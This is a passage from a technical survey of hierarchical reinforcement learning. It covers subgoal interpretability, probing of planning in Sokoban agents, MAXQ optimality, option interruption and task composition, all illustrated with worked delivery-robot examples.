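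The gain from subgoals was therefore about two percentage points, or three tasks. Mondal and Wang caution that differences of this size could partly reflect variation between runs. Updating the actor but not the decomposer gave 33.4%, lower than with no reinforcement learning. The decomposer also writes its list only once, before the agent starts, so the agent can't revise subgoals that turn out not to fit the website.

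## Do visible subgoals make an agent understandable?

A hierarchical robot can display its current subgoal, such as "carry the parcel to the south doorway". Klissarov and colleagues suggest that people could follow and correct an agent's reasoning at this level, which would be much harder if they saw only the forces at its joints. Whether this works depends on three properties that an experimenter can test separately. A subgoal is *readable* if a person can tell which states would satisfy it. It is *faithful* if it governs what the agent does, so that changing it changes the behaviour as expected. Its *coverage* is how much it shows of what matters to the person. The parcel subgoal, for example, shows the destination but not the route or any damage along the way.

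### Testing the delivery robot's display

An experimenter could test readability by showing people a subgoal and four pictures of the building, then asking which picture shows the subgoal completed. People who read "the robot is in the south doorway with the parcel" should nearly always choose correctly. People who see the vector (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) will have to guess, and will be right about 25% of the time. They might improve with practice, but only if the same vector keeps the same meaning.

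Faithfulness is harder to test, because a display can match the robot's behaviour without influencing it. If the robot uses the south door for 90% of its deliveries whatever its subgoal is, a screen that always shows "south doorway" will be right 90% of the time. The experimenter therefore has to set the subgoal by hand and calculate

P(robot goes north | subgoal is north) − P(robot goes north | subgoal is south)

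For this robot, the difference is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. For a robot that follows either subgoal 95% of the time, it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A difference near zero can mean that the display comes from a separate program that only describes the robot. It can also mean that the low-level policy has learned to ignore its subgoals, which Vezhnevets and colleagues designed their Worker to prevent.

An agent may report its current subgoal accurately and still abandon it soon after. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes HA², an agent that tells a human partner which subtask it is working on. Its high-level policy chooses a subtask again at every step, so the agent isn't committed to the subtask it reports. If such a policy had a 90% chance of keeping its subtask at each step, it would keep the same one for six steps only about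 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An agent that finishes each subtask before choosing another is more predictable, but slower to react to changes.

Coverage can be poor even when a subgoal is readable, faithful and stable. The south doorway is two squares east and four squares south of the parcel, so there are 15 shortest routes to it across an open floor. If a loose cable lies on the square one east and two south of the parcel, nine of the 15 routes cross it. The screen shows the same words for all 15 routes. Klissarov and colleagues make a similar point about software, where an extra layer of abstraction can help people see the whole program but also obscure important details.

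Ringstrom and Schrater (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, propose options that also record what may go wrong. The designer supplies f_g, the probability that an action completes the goal, and f_c, the probability that it violates no constraint. The best chance κ(x) of completing the goal from state x without a violation is then

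κ(x) = maxₐ [ f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

The first term is the chance of succeeding immediately. The second is the chance that the robot neither succeeds nor fails on this step, multiplied by the chance of succeeding later. If the robot must cross the cable once and has a 10% chance of snagging it, κ is 0.9. The option also records when and where the violation is likely, so the screen could show "south doorway, 10% risk of snagging the cable". If the robot can go around the cable, κ is 1 and the robot takes the fastest safe route.

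This method uses time to choose between two actions only when they have the same chance of success, so the robot would take an hour's detour to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. The method also needs a model of the environment, and it records only the violations that the designer listed. If the designer thought of cables but not of sleeping children, the display wouldn't show that the robot was about to wake a child.

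Another way to improve coverage is to make the low-level behaviour readable too. In Demin and Ponomaryov's grid world, a person can read each learned policy as a list of sensor readings and actions. This is practical for an agent with ten sensors and three actions, but not for one that controls the force at every joint.

### Explicit and latent subgoals

Explicit subgoals can be predicates, objects or sentences. A predicate such as "the robot holds the parcel" is the most exact, because the test that checks it also defines it. An object, such as "the desk", leaves people to guess what the robot will do there. A sentence can express almost anything, but a neural network has to turn it into numbers before a low-level policy can use it, so two sentences that mean the same to a person may lead to different behaviour. Numerical subgoals can also be explicit. For example, anyone with a floor plan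 can understand HIRO's "two east, four south".

An agent that learns its subgoals only from reward has no reason to make them readable. Suppose z is a latent subgoal and the first layer of the low-level policy multiplies it by a matrix W. If we rotate every subgoal with a matrix R and replace W with WR⁻¹, the layer computes

(WR⁻¹)(Rz) = Wz

and the robot behaves exactly as before. A code in which (1, 0) means the south doorway and (0, 1) the north one earns the same reward as a code in which they are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). There are infinitely many such codes, and in most of them no single number corresponds to anything a person could name.

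Latent subgoals can also carry more information. Choosing among four named subgoals conveys two bits. A vector of 16 numbers with ten distinguishable levels each conveys about 53 bits, which is enough to include the robot's speed and angle of approach. If those details increase the reward, training will tend to include them. Vectors are also easier to improve gradually, because a learning algorithm can adjust each number slightly but can't slightly adjust a word like "north".

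These advantages matter most when the agent sees only images. A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them change when the light in the doorway changes. Each named subgoal would need its own detector, usually trained on labelled pictures, but a network can learn to compress images without labels. The advantages can disappear when the observations are already short and meaningful. For example, Nachum and colleagues' agent did much better with raw positions as goals than with learned vectors.

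The main argument for explicit subgoals is that people can correct them without retraining the agent. If a meeting is about to block the south doorway, a supervisor who sees that a robot's subgoal is "south doorway" can change it to "north doorway". Latent subgoals are vectors, so the supervisor needs one program to translate them into words and another to translate the correction back. This may be feasible in simple settings, since Kobayashi and colleagues found codes with consistent meanings such as "go to blue". But if a vector is translated as "south doorway", the translation may leave out that the vector also makes the robot drive at full speed.

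A designer could represent a subgoal as a sentence plus a vector, to get both readability and detail. Training could then make the agent rely only on the vector, so that the sentence no longer affects its behaviour. An experimenter could detect this by changing the sentence, keeping the vector the same, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and lists 54 works that represent policies in a form people can understand. Hierarchical policies are the largest group, with 20 works, followed by rules with 12 and decision trees with 10. But only 12 of the 20 hierarchical works focus on interpretability. Saulières notes that researchers developed hierarchical reinforcement learning to improve performance and generalization, not to explain policies.

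Four of those 12 describe the high-level or low-level policies with symbolic labels or natural language. In three others, a planner produces a sequence of symbolic actions and the agent learns a low-level policy for each action. A delivery robot built this way would have a readable plan, but its movements between steps could be as opaque as a flat agent's.

### Do subgoals help people predict or correct an agent?

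Few experiments directly test whether visible subgoals make an agent understandable. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counts as explainable reinforcement learning proper, only 55 (23%) included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers (2025) write in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that user studies commonly ask people how clear or satisfying an explanation is, without testing what they can do with it.

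Gyevnar and Towers recommend measuring people's behaviour instead. Researchers can ask people to predict an agent's next action, identify its goal from a list, predict its next subgoal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. For the delivery robot, the last question could be how far the desk would have to move before the robot chose the north door. Predicting subgoals is most useful in long tasks, where the next action reveals little about the agent's plans.

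Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to determine an agent's true subgoal, so researchers may have to label subgoals by hand. A hierarchical agent stores a subgoal in memory, and researchers could use it as the correct answer when testing whether people can identify what the agent is trying to do. But the stored subgoal is a poor label if the low-level policy's actions don't depend on it. Displaying the subgoal can also make the test too easy, because someone can read "south doorway" on the screen and repeat it without understanding the agent.

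The closest controlled test is by Das, Kim and Chernova (2022), in *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems*. They studied 105 people in a complex restaurant planning task, where a computer recommended actions to novices. Some of the recommendations were poor, and the system could also stop giving advice altogether. The researchers compared three kinds of advice:

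- the recommended action alone;
- the action with a chain of causes, showing how it would make later actions possible;
- the action with the subgoal it served.

In a car factory, advice with a subgoal might be "Attach the lights to finish the internal assembly." People who saw subgoals detected and avoided more of the poor recommendations than people who saw either of the other two kinds of advice. They also performed better while receiving advice and more reliably after it stopped, which suggests that they had learned something about the task. In a direct comparison, people strongly preferred advice with subgoals.

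A subgoal may help because it gives people something to compare the action with. If the robot displays "carry the parcel to the south doorway" and then turns towards its charger, an onlooker can see that something is wrong. Das and colleagues' results are good evidence that readable, accurate subgoals help people spot mistakes, but the advice in their study came from a planner that linked each action to a subgoal. A neural network's subgoals may not be faithful enough to have the same effect.

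The HA² study, which did use a hierarchical reinforcement learning agent, reports that hearing or reading the agent's current subtask helped people adapt to it faster, particularly when the explanation was spoken. The agent performed as well as before. But participants wanted communication in both directions and found some of what the agent told them of little use. For example, it announced that it was trying to serve a plate when it could have said "Get out the way." The agent's high-level policy treats the person's position only as part of the layout and doesn't model what the person intends, so an accurate account of its subtask can't help the two coordinate their plans.

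*HiBRIDGE* (2026) tested hierarchical explanations of how a robot chose what to say in a group conversation. The system did not use reinforcement learning. Twenty participants compared a hierarchical and a flat explanation for each of four video clips, and chose the hierarchical one in 45 of the 80 judgements. When the researchers counted "both" for each side, participants favoured the hierarchical explanation for an average of 2.6 clips and the flat one for 1.5. But another comparison found no significant differences between hierarchical explanations, flat explanations and no explanation. People may therefore prefer hierarchical explanations without gaining much from them.

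Visible subgoals plausibly make reinforcement learning agents easier to supervise, but there is little direct evidence for this. Few experiments compare how well people predict or correct the same trained agent with and without seeing its subgoals.

### Reading a plan out of a flat agent

A flat agent has no subgoals to display, but its network may still contain a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for one in an agent that plays Sokoban. The agent has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. It can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned from reward, and nobody gave it subgoals or a model of the game. Its recurrent network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates three times before each move.

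The researchers tested whether these numbers predict what the agent will do. For each square, they asked from which direction the agent will next step onto it, and in which direction the agent will next push a box off it. Both questions have five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. To find the answer, they trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that give each answer k a score

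scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers for the square and wₖ is a list of learned weights. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. It has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to work out the agent's route by itself.

The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some were missing.

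The arrows also show how the agent builds its plan. It extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some levels, it first plans a short route, then replaces it with a longer one because the short route is blocked. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates. Over those updates, the probes got better at predicting what the agent would later do.

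To test whether the agent uses this plan, the researchers changed it. They added the probe's weights for an answer to the network's numbers for a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

This makes the network represent that answer more strongly. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used vectors of similar size from probes with random weights.

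| Route and source of the vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In layer 3, the trained probes outperformed the random ones by more than 70 percentage points for both kinds of route, which is strong evidence that the decoded plan influences the agent's behaviour. The evidence is weaker for boxes in layer 1, where the difference was about 25 points. Some random probes also worked surprisingly well, so part of the effect may come from disrupting the short route rather than from giving the agent a new plan. The 200 levels of each type came from only 25 handmade levels, each used in eight orientations.

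Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that a similar Sokoban network stores its plan in a form that people can read without probes. A *channel* in this network is a grid with one number per square. Many channels stand for movement in one direction, so a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will later move right. The network's weights extend a path by copying activity from one square to the next. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

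The researchers checked this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry paths cut the agent's success rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also made the weights that extend paths 40% stronger, which allowed an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level.

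Changing channels directly also controlled the agent better than using probes did. Changing the box channels made the agent take the intended alternative action 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probes. For channels that represent the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Both are lower because these channels affect the next action only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four other networks, but could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels in the network they studied most closely.

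A decoded plan of this kind covers more than a subgoal because it shows the route square by square. In Sokoban, that is nearly everything a person would want to know. In a real building, a probe for the delivery robot's route wouldn't show that the robot was about to scrape a door frame. Someone would have to train another probe for scrapes. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a second type of network, but they left open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

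Without interventions, a successful probe is weak evidence of a plan. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined puzzle-solving networks with a high-level and a low-level internal state. Probes could decode many features of the puzzles from these states. But in Sudoku and mazes, removing the directions the probes used changed the networks' behaviour about as little as removing random directions. Changing a whole state had a much larger effect.

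*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that answers true or false. The researchers split the model's activity into features, then ranked them separately by how much a probe relied on them and by how much they affected the answer. Many of the features the probe used most had little effect on the answer. A screen on the delivery robot could therefore show "heading for the south doorway", be right almost every time, and still depend on a part of the network that has no effect on the wheels.

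### Do written plans match the computation?

Language-model agents write their plans in readable sentences, but these sentences may not be faithful to how the agents choose their actions. An agent that writes "Next, I will open the to-do page" may open the page because it wrote that sentence. Or the network may already have been about to open the page, and the sentence only describes that choice. Changing the sentence would change the action only in the first case.

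*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the actions of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from the network's activity before and after it wrote its reasoning. Guessing would be right 25% of the time for one action and 0.4% of the time for a sequence of four. The simplest probe predicted the next action correctly 45.5% of the time before the reasoning and 50.6% afterwards. A larger probe reached 66.5% afterwards. But for sequences of five or more actions, the larger probe was more accurate using activity from before the reasoning than from after it.

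The model therefore seems to have had a rough plan before it wrote anything. Writing out its reasoning made its next action easier to predict but its longer route harder to recover. A person who reads only the text may miss part of the plan. But the text could affect what the model does, since the early plan may be a first guess that the reasoning changes.

*Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back. Probes could identify the type of situation as soon as the model had read the description. The paper concludes that the model then uses its reasoning to turn this assessment into a decision. It also warns that decoding information from a model doesn't prove that the model uses it. The type of situation is a property of the description, so decoding it early may show only that the model understood what it read.

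Taiyi Wang and colleagues tested a web agent that succeeded more often with a written checklist than without one, which suggests that the checklist influenced the agent. That result doesn't show whether each subgoal controls the action it describes. A more direct test would be to change "open the to-do page" to "open the settings page" in the checklist and see which page the agent opens.

An observer might be able to tell what one model is doing from its written reasoning, a property called *chain-of-thought monitorability*, but not what its successor is doing. Supervisors therefore have a reason to repeat faithfulness tests on each new model before they rely on what it writes.

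## Can the parts be learned separately and reused without loss?

Designers who divide an agent into parts hope to reuse each part elsewhere, or to improve one without rebuilding the rest. Klissarov and colleagues name two properties that would make this possible. *Modularity* means an agent can use the solution to a subtask regardless of how that solution works. *Compositionality* means it can combine such solutions to solve many larger problems. A delivery robot with a modular "leave the room" skill could use it when carrying parcels, letters or rubbish, and a designer could improve the skill without changing the programs that call it.

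Learning subtasks separately and reusing them both conflict with optimal behaviour when the best way to do one subtask depends on what comes next. A robot that learns a skill separately can't allow for the next subtask. If it learns the skill to suit a particular next subtask, the skill may be wrong when a different one follows.

### The two-door example

In a new building, the robot has picked up a parcel in room A and must carry it to a desk in room B. The near door is 3 steps from the parcel and 10 from the desk. The far door is 5 steps from the parcel and 4 from the desk. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The designer has supplied two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the desk".

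If the robot learns "leave the room" as a separate subtask, it learns to use the near door, because that takes 3 steps instead of 5. It then needs 10 more steps to reach the desk, for a total of 13. The route through the far door takes only 9, so the robot takes 4 extra steps even though it does each subtask as well as possible.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines two kinds of optimality that distinguish these routes. The 13-step policy is *recursively optimal* because each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards. Any policy that MAXQ converges to is optimal in this sense. The 9-step policy is *hierarchically optimal* because it earns the highest total reward of any policy the hierarchy allows. This hierarchy allows both routes because "leave the room" may end in either doorway.

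A hierarchically optimal policy can still be worse than the best flat one. If the designer had supplied only "leave by the near door", the best policy the hierarchy allowed would take 13 steps.

Dietterich chose the weaker standard for MAXQ on purpose. The robot can learn a recursively optimal "leave the room" without knowing where the desk is, so it can use the same skill for every desk. The robot takes the four extra steps because this skill ignores the desk's location. From some squares it takes no extra steps, because the door that is quicker to reach is also the better one for the desk.

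There can even be more than one recursively optimal policy. If both doors were 4 steps from the parcel, "leave the room" would have two equally good policies, but the whole delivery would take 14 steps with one and 8 with the other. MAXQ's convergence proof therefore requires a fixed order for breaking ties, which guarantees a single result but may select the longer route.

### Scoring the exits

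A designer can remove the loss by adding a pseudo-reward for ending the subtask in each doorway. If the pseudo-reward is −10 for the near door and −4 for the far one, the totals are −3 − 10 = −13 and −5 − 4 = −9, so the robot learns to use the far door. The pseudo-rewards needn't be exact. The robot will learn to choose the far door from the parcel's square as long as that door's pseudo-reward is more than two points higher.

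But these scores are correct for only one desk. If the next parcel is for a desk 2 steps from the near door and 8 from the far one, a robot using the same scores takes a 13-step route, although the shortest takes 5.

Dietterich describes two attempts to find the scores automatically. Dean and Lin (1995) start with guesses, solve all the subtasks, calculate what each exit was actually worth and repeat. In the two-door building, if both doors started with a score of zero, the first round would give them scores of −10 and −4, and the second would produce the 9-step route. Their method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly can take as long as solving the flat problem. Parr (1998) instead prepares policies for many sets of scores, chosen so that one of the policies comes as close as desired to the hierarchically optimal policy. This requires solving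 a series of large optimization problems for each subtask.

Mistakes in specifying exits can cause problems much worse than a detour. Suppose the designer counts the robot's subtask in room B as finished when it reaches the desk or leaves the room. A robot that has just come through the near door is 10 steps from the desk but only one from the door, so it goes straight back to room A. There it starts "leave the room" again, and it never delivers the parcel. The designer can fix this by counting only reaching the desk as success. Dietterich found such mistakes easy to make in his own experiments.

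### Giving each door its own subtask

The designer can also replace "leave the room" with "leave by the near door" and "leave by the far door". The parent task then chooses the far door, because its total of −5 − 4 = −9 is better than the near door's −3 − 10 = −13. If the desk moves, the robot can keep both skills and change only the parent's choice.

This works because each new subtask has a single exit. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain that if a subtask always ends in the same state whatever the agent does inside it, what happens afterwards adds the same amount to the value of every choice. The agent can therefore ignore what comes after the subtask without changing which choice is best. This is also why "fetch the parcel", which has a single exit, caused no loss in the earlier examples.

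Learning a separate skill for each door adds subtasks and gives the parent more to learn. A building with 100 rooms and four doors per room needs 400 leaving skills instead of 100. The parent, which previously had only one way to continue, now has to compare doors, so it must learn how far each one is from each desk. With 50 possible desks and two doors, that is 100 values.

A designer can write the two skills as one subtask that takes the door as an input. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that adding such inputs lets a MAXQ designer restore hierarchical optimality only in the subtasks where it matters.

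Marthi and colleagues warn that subtasks rarely have a single exit in practice. If the robot's state includes its battery level, "leave by the far door" can end with many different charges, depending on the route. A fast route that drains the battery might be the best way to reach the door but leave the robot worse off for the rest of the day. With two doors and 50 charge levels, learning a separate subtask for each combination would turn one skill into 100.

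### Letting the parent's values into the subtask

Instead of splitting a subtask, a designer can let the robot consider the future while it carries the subtask out. Andre and Russell (2002), in *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this for agents that follow a *partial program*, in which the designer writes the structure of the task and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. Marthi and colleagues describe the method as adding a third term to MAXQ's two:

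Q = Qᵣ + Q_c + Qₑ

Qᵣ and Q_c are MAXQ's values for the chosen action and for finishing the subtask, and Qₑ is all the reward after that. For the robot's first step along each route, the terms are:

| Route | Qᵣ | Q_c | Qₑ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −1 | −2 | −10 | −13 |
| Far door | −1 | −4 | −4 | −9 |

MAXQ uses only the first two terms to choose actions inside the subtask. Their sum is −3 for the near door and −5 for the far door, so the robot chooses the near door. With the third term, the robot chooses the far door, and the learned policy can be hierarchically optimal.

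The third term, Qₑ, is also the hardest to learn. Qᵣ and Q_c concern only the present room, but Qₑ can depend on the desk, the next parcel and everything else that affects the robot's future. The number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

Marthi and colleagues reduce this cost by learning where each choice is likely to make the subtask end. If P(e | s, a) is the probability of ending in state e after choosing action a in state s, then

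Qₑ(s, a) = Σ P(e | s, a) V(e)

where the parent supplies V(e), the value of continuing from each exit. In the two-door building, the parent supplies −10 for the near doorway and −4 for the far one. For the other desk, it would supply −2 and −8. The probabilities assume a particular policy for the rest of the subtask, however, so the robot may have to relearn some of them when new values make it change doors.

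Many variables can then be ignored, because a subtask needs exit values only for those that matter to the parent and that the agent can affect during the subtask. For example, a taxi driver who owns shares doesn't need to check the stock market before choosing a street, even though share prices affect the driver's future income.

Marthi and colleagues tested this in a taxi world with 36 squares, two passengers and 15,552 states. Averaged over ten runs, learning the exit probabilities worked slightly better than learning Qₑ directly. An agent that ignored the future after each subtask learned a slightly worse policy, because it was too willing to take generous passengers to remote places. The loss from recursive optimality was small in this task, but in the two-door building it adds 44% to the length of the journey.

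### Interrupting an option

A robot can also keep its skills as they are and stop using one when another looks better. Suppose it has a separate option for each door and sets out for the far one. After two steps, it is 3 steps from the far door and 5 from the near door. Someone then shuts the far door, and the robot would have to wait there for 20 steps. Under strict call-and-return, the rest of the journey takes 3 + 20 + 4 = 27 steps. Switching to the near door takes 5 + 10 = 15.

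Sutton and colleagues' rule uses the same two values as option-critic's termination update, Q(s, o) for continuing the option and V(s) for choosing again. At every step, the robot interrupts its option if Q(s, o) < V(s). Here Q(s, o) is −27 and V(s) is −15, so the robot turns back.

They prove that interruption can't lower the value of the robot's policy if these values are accurate. The argument starts with a robot that can interrupt only its first option and then follows its old policy without further interruptions:

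1. Until the interruption, the robot does exactly what it would have done anyway.
2. When it interrupts in state s, it gives up a future worth Q(s, o) for one worth V(s), which is higher.
3. In runs where it never interrupts, nothing changes, so its average return is at least as high as before.

The same reasoning applies to the second option the robot starts, the third, and so on. A robot that can interrupt every option therefore does at least as well as one that can interrupt none. It does strictly better from any state where it has some chance of interrupting.

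The proof doesn't cover a robot with wrong estimates. Suppose the far door is open, so continuing takes 3 + 4 = 7 steps, but the robot estimates that it could reach the desk through the near door in 6. It will interrupt a good option and take 15 steps instead of 7. Interruption also can't fix the original two-door problem if "leave the room" is the robot's only way out, because the robot has nothing better to switch to.

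In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven options, each of which leads straight to a landmark. The shortest route from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. If the agent can interrupt an option and turn towards the next landmark before reaching the current one, the journey takes 474 steps. The shortest possible route takes 425, so interruption removes almost three quarters of the extra steps without any new learning.

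In another example, an agent has to push a mass from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2. One option brings the mass to rest at position 1, and another takes it from anywhere beyond 0.5 to rest at position 2. If the agent completes the first option, it has to brake almost to a standstill halfway, and the task takes more than 200 steps. If it can interrupt the first option and switch to the second, the task takes 121. Most of the lost time comes from having to stop at the subgoal, which the task doesn't require.

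*Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) extends interruption from discounted rewards to average reward per step, a measure that suits a robot that delivers parcels all day with no final state.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

So far, the robot has done its subtasks one after another. Designers may also want to combine two goals into one, but a solution to each doesn't necessarily solve both.

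Abel and Ho illustrate this with a rat. Goal A is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and goal B is to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the big cheese is 8 metres north of the rat. The blue cheese is 4 metres north and 3 metres west, and the pink one is 4 metres north and 3 metres east. The shortest path for either goal runs diagonally to the small cheese and then to the big one, which is 5 + 5 = 10 metres.

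If the rat averages the two paths, the westward and eastward movements cancel. It walks straight to the big cheese and passes 3 metres from each of the small ones, so it achieves neither goal. The best path for the joint goal visits both small cheeses before the big one and is 5 + 6 + 5 = 16 metres long. Abel and Ho write the general point as

π\*_A ⊕ π\*_B ≠ π\*_(A⊕B)

where π\* is an optimal policy and ⊕ stands for some way of combining things. The left side combines finished behaviours. The right side combines the goals first and then looks for the best behaviour, which usually means learning or planning again.

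### Boolean task algebra

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Tasse et al., 2020) shows that, for some tasks, learned values can be combined with "and", "or" and "not" to get the optimal values for the combined task with no further learning. The tasks must share an environment in which every action has a predictable result, and they may differ only in which final states count as success.

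The algebra uses an *extended value function*, which stores a separate value for finishing at each possible goal, including goals the current task doesn't reward. An ordinary value function gives only the value of the best outcome, which isn't enough information to combine value functions.

Suppose the robot can finish at any of four desks. Desk 1 is by a window, desk 2 is by a window and has a phone, desk 3 has only a phone, and desk 4 has neither. They are 2, 6, 4 and 3 steps away, respectively. The robot earns 10 points for finishing at a suitable desk and loses 1 point for each step.

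| Task | Desk 1 | Desk 2 | Desk 3 | Desk 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every desk is suitable | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| No desk is suitable | −2 | −6 | −4 | −3 |
| Window | 8 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| Phone | −2 | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| Window and phone | −2 | 4 | −4 | −3 |
| Window or phone | 8 | 4 | 6 | −3 |
| Not phone | 8 | −6 | −4 | 7 |

"And" takes the smaller of the two values for each desk, and "or" takes the larger. For "not", the program adds the first two rows and subtracts the row for the task. For "not phone" at desk 1, this gives 8 + (−2) − (−2) = 8. The robot then goes to the desk with the highest value in the new row, which is desk 2 for "window and phone". Ordinary value functions would give only the value of the best desk for each task, which is 8 for "window" and 6 for "phone". Taking the smaller value, 6, would give the wrong answer for the combined task because the only desk with both is worth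 4.

Four desks allow 16 tasks, one for each set of suitable desks. The original method needs to learn only two base tasks to produce them all. The number of base tasks it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of goals.

*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the agent doesn't need even these base tasks. In the table, every number in the lower rows also appears in the same column of one of the first two rows. An agent that knows the first two rows can therefore build any other row by taking the first row's value for each suitable desk and the second row's value for the rest. In the paper's experiments, which included images and continuous control, learning extra base tasks did not improve performance. The method also combined tasks faster, both in the original algebra and in Skill Machines, which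 use such combinations in tasks with several stages.

These results don't help the rat, because "A and B" in the algebra means finishing in one state that satisfies both, and no single location contains both the blue and the pink cheese. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that the guarantees cover only goal-reaching tasks and that the algebra is designed for shortest-path problems. The robot can use the algebra to combine "a desk with a window" and "a desk with a phone", but not to add "and stay off wet squares on the way".

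The same paper says that the requirement that actions be predictable can be relaxed in practice, but Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that optimality may then be lost. Suppose a slippery ramp in the robot's building leads to desk 1 or desk 2 with equal probability in 2 steps, while a safe corridor to either one takes 6. If only one desk is suitable, the ramp is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 and the corridor to that desk is worth 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot learns to take the corridor. If both are suitable, the ramp always succeeds and is worth 10 − 2 = 8, but a robot that combines its two separate solutions will still take a corridor and earn 4. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof conclude that finding the best combined behaviour may require considering a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals. With 20 desks, there are about a million sets of suitable desks to consider.

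### Options that predict where and when they end

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that rewards make skills hard to combine because a value merges the probability of success with the time it takes. With a discount of 0.9, a value of 0.53 could mean certain success six steps later or a 53% chance of success now. They therefore replace an option's value with the probability P(y, k | x) that an option started in state x ends in state y after k steps. These endings include failures as well as successes.

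Two such options combine exactly. If the robot runs option 1 and then option 2, the probability that it ends in state z after t steps in total is

P₁₂(z, t | x) = Σ P₂(z, t − k | y) P₁(y, k | x)

where the sum covers every intermediate state y and duration k. Suppose the robot always reaches the far doorway, in 5 steps with probability 0.8 and 6 steps with probability 0.2. From there, it reaches the desk in 4 or 5 steps with equal probability. The whole journey then takes 9 steps with probability 0.4, 10 with probability 0.5 and 11 with probability 0.1. If the battery will last for exactly 10 more steps, the robot knows before it sets out that its chance of success is 90%.

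The battery can have its own small model, because its charge after the journey depends only on how long the journey takes. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that predictions for the whole state can be split this way under certain conditions. The main condition is that every step of an option must have the same effect on the other parts of the state until the option reaches its goal. So if some squares contain chargers, the robot must avoid them unless charging is its current goal. With 200 squares and 50 charge levels, the designer needs one model with 200 states and another with 50, instead of a single model with 10,000. If someone fits a new battery, only the battery model has to change.

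They also give a condition under which planning with such options loses nothing. If every action has a predictable result and there is an option for every final state and final action, a search over sequences of options can find an optimal plan. This extends the idea of splitting "leave the room" by door to every possible ending, and it has the same drawback of adding more options to search. With 200 final squares, there are already 8 million sequences of three options.

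Combining options can shorten the search. In one example, an agent needs $10 to enter a bar and earns $1 each time it picks up passengers at two hotels and takes them to the airport. The plan takes 32 options if the agent plans one subgoal at a time, but only 12 if it treats each round trip as a single option. The number of possible sequences for earning the $10 falls from 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, to 4¹⁰, or about a million. Ringstrom and Schrater note that a search with only these larger options might miss the solution to some other problem.

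Knowledge of a task's rules can also be reused. If a parcel must be scanned before it is sealed, and someone has already sealed it unscanned, no route in any building can complete the task. The planner can work this out once and discard such plans everywhere. But a task that the rules permit may still be impossible in a particular building.

A planner can predict accurately and still produce a poor plan. In the most elaborate example, a simulated honey badger has to fetch a key, honey and flowers without dying of thirst. Its moves go in the intended direction 95% of the time, but the best sequence the planner finds has only a 30% chance of success. The planner fixes this sequence in advance, so the agent loses the advantage of interruption. Ringstrom and Schrater do not address plans that react to what has happened, which they leave for future work.

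### Reuse in new tasks and changed settings

The four-room experiments by Sutton and colleagues show both a benefit and a drawback of reusing a skill. Agents were given ready-made options for travelling to doorways and tested with two different goals. They reached both goals much sooner than agents without these options, even in the first episode. But when the best route ended with several single steps, an agent that had only the doorway options did worse in the long run than one that chose single actions, because it had to travel between doorways until it happened to stumble on the goal.

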